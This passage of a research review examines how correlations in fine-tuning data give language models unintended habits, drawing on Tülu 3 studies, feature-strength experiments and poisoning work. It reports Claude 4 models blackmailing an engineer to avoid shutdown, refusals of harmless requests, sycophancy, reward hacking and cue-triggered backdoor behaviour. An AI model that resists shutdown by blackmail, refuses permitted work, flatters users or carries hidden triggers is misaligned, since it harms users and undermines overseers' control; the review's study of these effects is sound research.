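Two teams found Tülu 3's habit of ending mathematics solutions with "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues started from the model's behaviour, while *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* started from the training data. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, most of which people can label, such as "lists" or "mentions of dogs". The researchers ran training examples through a language model, recorded which features were active in each prompt and response, and looked for pairs that occurred together unusually often but had unrelated meanings. In a sample of 10,000 examples (about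 1 per cent of the mixture), features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in prompts occurred together with a feature for "hope" in responses. When the researchers instead gave the examples to a language model and asked it to list surprising correlations, it missed this one.

The paper then tested the finding on Tülu 3 with new prompts that varied five candidate features. The phrase appeared when a problem had several parts and featured a character. These cues also triggered it in some coding problems, where it makes little sense. Mathematics questions with a single part and no character triggered it less often. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base model on its own post-training data, never used the phrase.

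The phrase came from the formatting instructions that the developers of Tülu 3 gave to the language model that wrote the solutions. Such an instruction would normally apply to every solution in a dataset, whether or not the problem has numbered parts. This makes confounding a more likely explanation than an artefact within the dataset. In that case, the numbered parts and the characters only indicate which source a problem came from, most likely one of the "Persona" sets. The 93 per cent figure for two-part problems isn't enough to confirm this without the matching figure for one-part problems.

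Murray and colleagues established that the SFT data cause the habit. They trained a grid of models, varying the number of two-part problems with the phrase and the number with the phrase deleted. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it, so it was not left over from pretraining. The other models used it less often as the researchers removed examples with the phrase or added examples without it. This is expected, because the SFT objective rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data. A repair can therefore reduce the habit without removing every bad example.

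### Small sets of examples with wide effects

Tülu 3 sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' language models, including Claude, although the 220 prompts about its own identity are only about 0.02 per cent of the mixture. The model probably learned to answer "Ai2" when asked who made an AI model, since that was the correct answer for every identity prompt it saw. A lack of information about Claude is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic announced Claude in March 2023 and the base model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023.

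This case also shows that a hit count can understate a link. TURF found only 212 hits out of 1,000 for questions about the creator of an AI model, far fewer than for formal vocabulary and code. But TURF always retrieves 1,000 response attributes, even if the data contain only about 220 relevant examples. The link is probably close to perfect in the other direction, meaning that nearly every training prompt that asks who made the model gets the answer "Ai2".

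Tülu 3 also refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13, which Apple released in 2021. A keyword search of the training data was enough to find the reason. In several examples, the assistant refuses to give technical details of the phone, apparently to teach the model not to reveal confidential information. The model learned to refuse when the phone's name appeared. The examples didn't require this association, but a product's name is easier to recognise than a request for confidential information.

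Other failures come from bad data. In one training example, a parent asks how to get a child interested in reading, and the response is a short story called "Alex's Literary Adventure". There are many like it, and Tülu 3 now answers some short factual questions with fiction. It did so about 8 per cent of the time on the questions that Murray and colleagues tested. A reviewer who read these examples one by one would notice the problem, but would not notice the problems in the examples about identity or the mathematics solutions. Cleaning up individual examples is therefore worthwhile, but it leaves most of the associations in this section in place.

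### The invention questions

The most detailed experiment involves the invention questions in CoCoNot, which make up about 250 of its 11,000 prompts. Their answers correctly deny false premises, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, but Tülu 3 learned to deny true premises as well. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that Franklin did not invent it.

Murray and colleagues retrained the model many times, varying the number of examples that correctly reject a false invention claim and the number of new examples that accept a true one. They then measured how often each model denied true claims. Models denied true claims less often when trained on fewer rejections or more acceptances. Because the researchers changed only these examples, the results show that training on the invention questions without enough contrasting examples caused the model to deny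 true claims.

The models kept the behaviour that CoCoNot was supposed to teach after the repairs. All of them still rejected more than 90 per cent of false invention claims. If this includes the models trained on few or none of the 250 rejections, those examples contributed little, because the model could reject false claims without them.

In a second series, the researchers again varied the number of invention rejections, but compared models trained with and without the rest of CoCoNot. The models trained without it denied true claims less often in every comparison. The remaining CoCoNot prompts are not about inventions in this format, but they made the model more likely to contradict users in general, which added to the effect of the 250 invention rejections. Examining only the invention questions would therefore underestimate the problem. Testing one dataset at a time would too, because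 a set of rejections that looks harmless may do more damage in a mixture that already contains many other rebuttals.

These results come from models after SFT only. The researchers did not repeat preference training and reinforcement learning for each altered dataset, so they can't say how much of the difference would remain in a finished model.

### What happens in later training

Ai2 released versions of Tülu 3 after SFT, after preference training with DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Murray and colleagues followed three links through these stages in the 8-billion-parameter model: short answers in Malay and Indonesian, Python code without an introduction, and a type of mathematical solution that depends on a long, elaborate framing of the question. Each stage strengthened some links and weakened others, but none disappeared, and the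 researchers found no way to predict the changes. The link between LaTeX and sympy also survived, even though the final stage rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and made-up program output often leads to wrong answers.

Independent evidence on persistence comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, who measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, at each stage of three open models. Their scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, in per cent, were:

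| Test | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Validates or avoids challenging a user who wants advice | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, Tülu 3 already had at least 90 per cent of its final score on all three tests. Preference training then raised one score by 7 points, left another almost unchanged and lowered the third, although many researchers had blamed this stage for sycophancy because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. SFT explains only part of these scores, since the base model already scored high on all three tests.

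Sycophancy is a general tendency, so these figures don't show what happens to a link between a particular cue and a response. CoCoNot was meant, among other things, to make Tülu 3 less sycophantic, but after SFT the model agreed with users' opinions more often than the base model did. A model that denies that Franklin invented the lightning rod but echoes its user's politics seems to have learned to disagree when asked certain kinds of question, probably without learning when disagreement is appropriate.

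Later training stages can also introduce associations, which TURF would miss because it searches only the SFT data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model, began to comply during DPO with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire used probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) to identify the preference examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

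Murray and colleagues suggested that the shifts they could not predict might come from the features that DPO rewards or penalises through its preferred and rejected responses. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) supports this idea. It used a sparse autoencoder to predict which behaviours DPO would change in a model trained on Dolci, the post-training data of Olmo 3, and the predictions closely matched the actual changes ($R^2$ of 0.9). That result is for changes in behaviour overall, and we don't yet know whether the method would have predicted a change as narrow as the one in short Malay answers.

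### Larger models and longer prompts

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that share the same SFT data and have very similar later training, so they allow a fairly clean comparison of model sizes. Murray and colleagues tested three links: short answers in Malay and Indonesian, Python without an introduction, and the solution format that depends on a character's backstory. The smallest model showed the links most consistently, but all three sizes had clearly learned them, and the links did not weaken steadily with size. Although a larger model understands requests better, the data contain these links whatever its size, and relying on them lowers the training loss, so there is little reason to expect scale alone to remove them.

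Longer prompts help more. When other exchanges between a user and the assistant came before the invention question, Tülu 3 denied true claims less often than when it saw the question alone. This happened whether the exchanges accepted true invention claims, rejected false ones, or came from unrelated datasets. Ten examples of rejection left fewer wrong denials than one example of acceptance.

Oddly, examples of rejection reduce rejection. Murray and colleagues propose that this happens because the invention questions appeared in training as short, isolated prompts, so any preceding text makes a prompt look less like them. This fits the idea that a model infers which source a prompt resembles and answers accordingly, since a question that follows a conversation looks more like something from a source of longer exchanges.

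System prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, have a similar effect. When the researchers repeated their robustness tests on Claude models with the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them, the failure rates fell greatly but not to zero. The prompts' length may be one reason, and their instructions on how Claude should behave may be another. In either case, tests without a system prompt will find more failures than users of a finished product encounter. Conversely, a model that passes its tests inside a chat application may fail when another company calls it with a short prompt and no instructions.

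### Commercial models of late 2025

Murray and colleagues also ran SURF on six commercial models that were current in late 2025 and have since been replaced. They searched for five behaviours in situations that didn't call for them: writing code, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, using mathematics, contradicting the user, and refusing. The table gives the percentage of each search's final 75 prompts and responses that violated the rubric.

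| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Analysis | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Rebuttal | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

The figures measure how successful each search was. A score of 100 for refusals means that, after many rounds of searching for prompts that cause unwarranted refusals, all 75 final prompts did so. It does not show how often the model refuses harmless requests in general. A low score may mean that the model is robust or that the search missed its weak points, as the researchers note about the low scores for mathematics.

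Comparisons between models are even less reliable. The attributes that SURF combined came from Tülu 3's training prompts, which may have made Tülu 3's failures easier to find than other models' failures. Claude Opus 4.5 also judged its own responses. Some gaps are still too large to ignore, such as the one on refusals between Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude models.

Individual failures of other models resemble those of Tülu 3. GPT-5.1 responded to a short list of suggestions for sunny, rainy and snowy days by writing a Python program, apparently because each suggestion began with "if". Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary request for a PHP function whose name included the word "voucher", and warned the user that the request was probably illegal. When a user said they had accidentally locked their son in a room, Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle and replied that the boy was a donkey.

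The cause can only be inferred for these models, because outsiders cannot search the training data, count how often a cue and a response occur together, or retrain the model without a suspect source. The resemblance to Tülu 3 makes an origin in the training data plausible. But when the researchers asked Haiku 4.5 about a grid of small sums, it denied most of the correct ones and tended to accept those in which the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. A link between a question template and a denial would not predict these exceptions, since the template is the same for every sum.

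### Safety data written mainly as chat

Developers can investigate their own closed models, and Anthropic has published one such study. In tests that put Claude 4 models in charge of tools in a fictional company, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had generalised badly, or the safety training had gaps. They concluded that gaps were largely responsible. The great majority of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary user chats without tools, so good conduct was associated with the chat format, and there were hardly any examples of it with tools.

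To test whether variety in format mattered, the researchers modified reinforcement-learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in a chat. They kept the request unchanged but added longer, more varied system prompts and definitions of tools the model did not need. Adding these tasks to training made misbehaviour in the blackmail scenario and similar tests fall somewhat faster. Since the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct also depended partly on the name.

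Format explains only part of this, however. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chats in which users ask for advice about an ethical dilemma of their own. The chats contained no tools and the AI had no decision to make, yet training on them cut misbehaviour in the tool-based tests nearly to zero. Getting the same improvement from scenarios that closely imitated the tests took about 28 times as much data. Evidently, what the model learned in chats could carry over to work with tools when the responses explained the reasons for acting well. If all the examples of a behaviour share one format, a developer therefore has reason to suspect that the model has associated the behaviour with that format, but only a test in the other format will show whether it has.

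## Which feature a model learns when two always occur together

Suppose every coding example in a small dataset is in Spanish and every prose example is in English. A developer fine-tunes a model to put the Spanish code in category X and the English prose in category Y. The model could learn to sort by language or by whether the text is code, and either rule fits every training example. Only Spanish prose or English code would show which rule it had learned, and the dataset contains neither.

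Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, describe this situation as a tie in the training loss. For the Spanish example it reads

$$L(\theta_{\text{code}}) \approx L(\theta_{\text{Spanish}}),$$

where the two $\theta$s stand for models that follow each rule. As with the pictures of stars and moons, the loss contains nothing that favours the rule the developer had in mind, so the model's prior tendencies break the tie.

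Gao and colleagues used an arithmetic task to test which of two rules a model learns when both fit the training data. Each training example has two numbers and an answer. The first number is always two less than the answer and the second is always two more, so "add 2 to the first" and "subtract 2 from the second" are both always correct. For the test pair 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule in 65.3 per cent of test cases and the second in 34.7 per cent. These figures add up to 100, so the model always did the arithmetic correctly but did not always use the same number. The first number was in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the preference for the first could have come from its position or its script.

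### Why some features are easier to learn

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained networks on data in which several features predicted the label equally well. The networks tended to rely on the feature that was easiest to decode from the untrained network's activity, sometimes when a harder one predicted the label better. The neglected feature could often still be partly decoded from the trained network, so finding the intended feature there doesn't prove that the network uses it.

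Pretraining affects which features a language model learns easily during fine-tuning. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that they could predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model from how easily it can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias in reinforcement learning. Counting how often features and responses occur together measures only the evidence in the data, so two associations with identical counts can have quite different effects on the model.

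### Measuring the strength of a feature

In 2026 a researcher tried to express a feature's advantage as a single number, its *feature strength*. The experiments used 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, formal or casual, and truthful or lying. For each pair of features, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote passages with all four combinations of values, and a second model checked them. Both categories used the same pool of topics, so the topic didn't predict the category.

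| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | Training, category X | Test |
| **English** | Test | Training, category Y |

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model had to label each passage X or Y without being told what the labels meant. In training, the X passages were Spanish code and the Y passages were English prose. The test passages were Spanish prose and English code. A model that had learned to sort by language would label the Spanish prose X and the English code Y, while one that had learned to recognise code would do the opposite. In this case the model sorted by language.

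The 37 features form 666 pairs, and the researcher could build 663 of them. Each of those had two contests, one with each diagonal as the training data, for a total of 1,326.

The margin of victory for language over code is the average of two log-odds, one for each test cell:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(X \mid \text{Spanish prose})}{P(Y \mid \text{Spanish prose})} + \log\frac{P(Y \mid \text{English code})}{P(X \mid \text{English code})}\right].$$

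A positive $D$ means that the model follows the language, and a negative one means that it follows the presence of code. The unit is the nat, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The researcher then looked for a strength $s$ for every feature such that

$$D(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

across all the pairs. This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. For example, if language had a strength of 9, code 4 and lying −3, language would beat code by 5 nats, or odds of about 150 to 1, and code would beat lying by 7.

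The researcher tested the scores by fitting them on all pairs but one and predicting the pair left out. The predictions explained 74 per cent of the variation in the margins ($R^2 = 0.74$) and were right about the winner in 92.4 per cent of pairs. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4 per cent of the time.

AI agents carried out most of this work from a human's ideas, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80 per cent. The main worry is the generated passages, which received only spot checks. If Claude wrote lies in a distinctive tone, for instance, a contest between lying and tone would not cleanly separate the two. The broad ranking deserves more trust than any single result, because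 fine-tuning four other models on 100 of the pairs gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92.

### Strong and weak features

The strongest features include the language of a passage and leetspeak (spelling that replaces letters with digits), both of which are visible in nearly every word. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and references to being an AI are among the weakest. A developer training a classifier to detect lies therefore has to be especially careful that the lies don't also differ from the truthful examples in style.

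When two features always occur together in training data, a model can almost entirely ignore the weaker one. In one training set, lying always occurred with emotional tone. The model trained on it was given a passage with a flat tone in which every sentence was plainly false, including a claim that the tides come from clockwork engines that Emperor Neptune VII installed beneath the Atlantic in 1812. The model put the passage in the unemotional category by 5.6 nats, which is odds of about 270 to 1.

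Making the losing feature more obvious, as in this passage, moved the result towards it by 3.7 nats on average. This reversed 58 per cent of the near-ties but none of the clear results, which had margins of 10 to 30 nats. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, gave more weight to all the safety-related features, with a substantial increase for harmfulness and smaller increases for the others.

A developer can partly forecast these results from the base model. The researcher measured how much each feature changes the model's internal activity at the last token before the answer. The ranking of features by this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking by strength in fine-tuning. Averaging the activity over the whole passage lowered the correlation to 0.63, probably because the average misses features that occur in only one place. A random string of characters, for example, had far more influence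 on fine-tuning than its average activity suggested.

However, a single score can't always predict which feature a model learns. The model learned mood when happy passages were confident and sad ones hedged, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. The researcher found no rule that predicts such reversals, though they were more common for features with related internal activity. Results can also be erratic when two features are nearly equal in strength. About 40 per cent of the training runs on such pairs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every passage, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

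### Telling the model which feature to use

If a model would otherwise learn a strong but irrelevant feature, a developer can try naming the intended one in the prompt. In the 2026 experiments, for example, a naming prompt instructed the model to sort passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. Naming a feature made the fine-tuned model rely on it more in the large majority of cases, and usually did so even when the model had previously favoured the other feature. The model relied less on a few of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because it already relied on them almost completely. In the larger model, naming helped even with the lying feature.

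Explanations can also resolve ambiguous examples in a prompt, without any training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) found that simple explanations written from a template could change which feature a model preferred. Another technique, inoculation prompting, names the unwanted cue during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that this recovered most of the lost accuracy in an experiment with restaurant reviews.

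Gao and colleagues got less encouraging results, because they removed the instruction before testing the model. In their arithmetic task, telling the model during training to use the second number raised its accuracy from 34.7 to 51.6 per cent. But when the first number was the intended one, naming it lowered accuracy from 65.3 to 54.2 per cent. Identifying the numbers by script worked no better, as accuracy fell to 56.3 per cent for the Chinese numerals and rose only to 36.8 per cent for the English words.

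Another experiment used a medical task in which some case descriptions included an early suggestion about the diagnosis. In training, that suggestion was right 70 per cent of the time. On test cases where the suggestion was always misleading, ordinary fine-tuning reached 37.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.8 per cent on the same cases without a suggestion. Training with an instruction to treat suggestions as hypotheses raised accuracy on the misleading cases to 43.7 per cent. Training with a different instruction, which named both the right principle and the mistake to avoid, lowered it to 20.7 per cent.

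The results may be uneven because a model can learn to follow the intended rule only when the instruction is present. This matters little for a classifier, whose developer controls the prompt and can leave the instruction in place. But an assistant's users write their own prompts and won't remind it to ignore how formal the wording is.

### Grammar and subject matter

Shaib showed that a grammatical pattern can also become such a cue. The 21,606 training examples used pairs of entities from Wikipedia with a known relation, such as a place and its country. Each relation had its own syntactic template, so template and relation always occurred together. The wording was deliberately neutral. For instance, a prompt about a country ended with "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to supply the country's name.

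After training, the researchers tested five variants of each prompt. The table below uses a simpler question to illustrate what each variant changes, and gives scores for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct model. The last column shows the model's accuracy when the same entities appeared in a template from another domain, such as a place and its country in the template for genres.

| Variant | Example | Own template | Template from another domain |
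|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same grammar | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, new grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the exact wording, accuracy also fell in the smaller models, from 0.93 to 0.42 with 1 billion parameters and from 0.92 to 0.51 with 7 billion. Larger models did better on paraphrases in the original domain, where accuracy rose from 0.53 in the smallest model to 0.84 in the largest, but only slightly better on templates from another domain.

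The drop is large, but some of the wrong answers were reasonable. When the researchers put Catalonia into the template for the relation "instance of", the model answered "province" instead of the expected "Spain". A place has a country, a continent and a type. The wording was neutral, so the template was the main clue in training to which of these was the right answer. The model had learned a rule that fitted its data, as in the Spanish code example.

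The other variants limit what one can conclude about grammar. The model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but this example is not typical, since random words with the right grammar brought accuracy down to 0.13. The high score for antonyms does not necessarily show that the model ignored the meaning, because one of the antonym prompts says that two things "lack a superficial detachment", which is close to saying that they are connected. The results show that the model relied on the vocabulary of a familiar template as well as its grammar.

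Shaib then looked for the same problem in ordinary training data from FLAN v2, one of Tülu 3's sources. Its builders made the prompts by inserting data into fixed templates, with a different set for each task. The researchers tried every template on each input, and counted a template as in-domain for that input if the model answered correctly and cross-domain if it didn't. They then tested variants of each template. When judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 with synonym variants of the in-domain templates and 0.48 with those of the cross-domain ones. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.69 to 0.36.

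This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. The cross-domain group consists of wordings the model had already failed on, so near-copies would probably score worse whatever caused the failure. By Shaib's criteria, a model that relies on grammar should also do well in-domain with antonyms and random words, but OLMo 2 scored only 0.46 and 0.15 on those. Some groups were probably very small, since all of Llama 4 Maverick's in-domain scores on this task are multiples of one sixth. Shaib notes that the training data of GPT-4o and Llama 4 are unknown, so the cause of their errors is uncertain.

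### Supervised and preference training

In 2025 researchers tested whether changing the training method helps a model avoid learning the wrong feature. They compared SFT with two kinds of preference training, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation). DPO needs pairs of responses, while KTO needs only single responses marked as good or bad. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, following explicit constraints, and answering questions about a supplied document. The researchers set the degree of spurious correlation at either 10 or 90 per cent and also varied its form. In some datasets an irrelevant feature could explain the answers, and in others the examples covered only a narrow part of the task.

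The stronger correlation often, but not always, reduced performance. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while SFT did better on complex tasks that depended heavily on the supplied context. No method was best on every task, so a developer can't rely on choosing the right one to make up for a flawed dataset.

The feature-strength experiments showed almost no difference between SFT and DPO. In feature pairs with a clear winner, the same feature determined the model's behaviour after either method. The two findings are compatible, because those experiments used perfect correlations, which left no counterexamples for either method to learn from. With a correlation of 90 per cent, some examples contradict the misleading feature, and some methods may use them better than others.

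### Adding feature strength to a data audit

Two equally large imbalances may not be equally serious, and an audit that only counts co-occurrences would miss the difference. Suppose that in one mixture 95 per cent of the requests that get a short answer are in Malay, and in another 95 per cent of such requests contain a particular emoji. If language is a much stronger feature than the emoji, the first imbalance is more likely to make the model give short answers for the wrong reason. The strength of the intended feature matters just as much. An imbalance that is harmless when the intended feature is as obvious as the presence of code could be serious when the model is supposed to notice that a statement is false.

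Counterexamples are also less effective against a strong feature. In the 2026 experiments, adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data was enough for the model to handle the other in 69 per cent of pairs, but the model failed systematically when the unintended feature was ahead by more than about 12.7 nats. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that contrasting data can also create a new problem by shifting a trait from the task to a trigger in the prompt.

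A team can use this idea without the published ranking. For each large imbalance, it can write a few hundred prompts that cover all four combinations of the intended and the surface feature, fine-tune a small model on the prompts that have both features or neither, and test it on the prompts that have only one. This takes far less compute than training on the full mixture. Repeating the test with the two sets swapped is also sensible, because for some pairs the model then learns the other feature. The result helps the team decide which imbalances to repair first. It does not predict how often the finished model will misbehave, because the features are perfectly correlated in the test's training data and rarely are in a real mixture.

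It is also uncertain how well classifier results carry over to open-ended behaviour. The researcher checked this by training models to behave in one of two ways depending on the passage, such as cheerfully or gloomily. For pairs with a clear winner, the behaviour always followed the same feature as the classifier's labels. But these checks used an earlier set of 21 features and only two behaviours at a time. After extending the tests to six correlated features, the researcher concluded that the ranking from two-way contests does not simply generalise.

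Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 gives short answers in Malay, which is at least what one would expect if language is a strong feature. But the idea that a model learns only one of two co-occurring features may be too simple for an assistant, since the question still determines the content of the answer while the language determines its length.

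## How adding a harmless source can strengthen an association

Before adding a dataset to a mixture, a team might fine-tune a small model on that dataset alone and look for odd behaviour, but this check can fail. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), mentioned in the previous section, describes sets of examples that had little or no effect on a model by themselves but taught it a new behaviour once the researchers added harmless examples of the same kind.

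### Number lists that teach a model German

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so the 5,000 examples contain no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists and asked it everyday questions. It never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

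Next, they added number lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name, without the instruction about German. With 100,000 of these clean lists in the training set, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even if the output has no visible connection to the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and earlier work found it only when both models had started from the same weights. Three other experiments show that clean data can have the same effect without it:

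- **Bird names.** When Michael asks for a bird, the answer is an archaic name from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Other users get names from the same book that are still in use. The researchers then tested whether the model answered unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century.
- **Reward hacking.** The assistant games the stated criterion for a task, under a system prompt that tells it to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples are the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. After training on both, the model sometimes gave harmful answers under the grading prompt. It told one user that button batteries are safe for a child to swallow.
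- **Handwritten digits.** A small image classifier learns from digits 0 to 4 that have a white patch in one corner and the label 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The clean examples are digits 0 to 4 with no such patch and the right labels. The test is whether the patch makes the classifier read a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B and the digit classifier, in per cent.

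| Behaviour | Training data compared | With cue, no clean data | With cue, clean data | Without cue, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 5,000 examples with the cue; the same plus 100,000 clean | 0 | 72.0 | 0 |
| 19th-century persona | 600 with the cue; the same plus 20,000 clean | 8.1 | 71.9 | at most 6.1 |
| Misaligned answers | 970 with the cue; 194 with the cue and 776 clean | 6.7 | 15.7 | 4.5 |
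| Digits read as 7 | 500 with the cue; the same plus 9,000 clean | 9.8 | 60.5 | at most 0.3 |

The misalignment result is the smallest, and the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time under the grading prompt. The persona rate is probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers from runs with Google's Gemma 3 4B that the judge had counted as showing a persona, and found a coherent one in only 55.5 per cent. Many of the others contained archaic fragments, but these too appeared only in answers to Michael.

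### Training length and proportions

Adding clean data also lengthens training, which could explain the rise. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B on only the 5,000 lists for Michael, for as many steps as the largest mixture, and it still never answered in German. Even 100,000 lists for Michael, without clean data, produced German at most 4 per cent of the time. In the reward-hacking and digit experiments, every run had the same number of steps. The classifier learned to respond to the patch much more strongly with clean data, even though it saw each patched digit only about 8 times, compared with about 38 times without clean data. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered the rate to 6.2 per cent, so not all extra data strengthens the association.

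The proportion of clean data also matters. When the researchers kept the training set at 30,000 number lists and varied the share written for Michael, the rate of German answers was zero at both ends of the range and reached 58.7 per cent at a share of 30 per cent. In a second set of runs, the rate at that share was only 36.7 per cent and the peak came at a slightly higher share, so the peak's exact height and position are uncertain. The persona was most common when between 2 and 15 per cent of the examples had archaic names. A team that trained one model on the suspect examples and another on the clean ones would therefore find almost nothing wrong with either model.

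The model also needs a feature that distinguishes the two sets. Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated German answers in all nine settings tested, including some where more than 90 per cent of answers had been in German.

### A regression model of the effect

A small calculation shows how clean data can have this effect. Suppose a model can attribute a trait either to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, or to the cue, such as the name Michael. Let $a$ be the weight on the task and $b$ the weight on the cue. There are $n$ examples with both task and cue, which should have a trait score of 1, and $m$ clean examples with only the task, which should score 0. Ridge regression, which fits the data while penalising large weights, minimises

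$$n(1-a-b)^2 + m\,a^2 + \lambda(a^2+b^2).$$

The penalty $\lambda$ represents the tendency of fine-tuning to keep a model close to where it started. The solution for the cue is

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda/n + \lambda/(m+\lambda)}.$$

With $n=10$ and $\lambda=1$, the weights are:

| Clean examples $m$ | Weight on task $a$ | Weight on cue $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
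| 100 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Without clean examples, the task and the cue always appear together, so the penalty leads to equal weights on both. Putting weight on the task increases the error on clean examples, so adding them shifts weight to the cue. More clean data can't raise $b$ above $n/(n+\lambda)$, or 0.91 here, because that limit depends on the number of examples with the cue.

An even split doesn't match the experiments, in which the cue had almost no effect without clean data. The version by Clarke and colleagues therefore uses separate penalties, $\kappa_T$ for the task and a much larger $\kappa_C$ for the cue. The network probably represents the task far more strongly than a single name, so a smaller weight on it is enough to produce the trait. (This is the same idea as feature strength in the previous section.) Their version also includes a number $q$ between 0 and 1 for how closely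 the clean examples resemble the others. The weight on the cue becomes

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + \kappa_C/n + \kappa_C/(\kappa_T + q\,m)}.$$

With the illustrative values $\kappa_T = 50$ and $\kappa_C = 1{,}500$, training on 5,000 examples with the cue and no clean data gives a weight of 0.96 on the task and 0.03 on the cue. If the clean examples match perfectly ($q=1$), adding 1,000 of them raises the weight on the cue to 0.37, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. If they are unrelated ($q=0$), the weight on the cue stays at 0.03. According to this account, the model learns the trait from the lists for Michael alone but ties it to number lists. The test questions mention Michael but contain no number lists, so the trait doesn't appear.

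The digit classifier supports this explanation. Without clean data, it classified 83.5 per cent of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7, so it had associated the wrong label with those digits rather than with the patch. Measurements inside two of the language models also support it. The model trained only on lists for Michael had moved slightly towards German on all prompts, while the model trained on the mixture had moved much further, but only on prompts that mentioned Michael.

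The model has other flaws. It predicts a peak at a share of $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, so a peak at or below 15 per cent, as with the bird names, would require $q$ to be about 0.03 or less, which is hard to believe when the prompts in both sets ask for the name of a bird. The model also implies that examples with the cue cannot transmit the trait by themselves, but Gemma 3 4B began to answer Michael in German when trained on 50,000 of them, and always did so with 200,000. The choice of optimiser also matters, but the regression doesn't include one. Clarke and colleagues describe their model as a simplified hypothesis.

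### Behaviour that clean data hides

In other cases, the examples with the cue have a large effect by themselves, and adding clean data confines that effect to prompts that contain the cue. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment* when the behaviour is harmful. Besides the recipes and educational code described earlier, they mixed Betley and colleagues' insecure code with ordinary, helpful chats.

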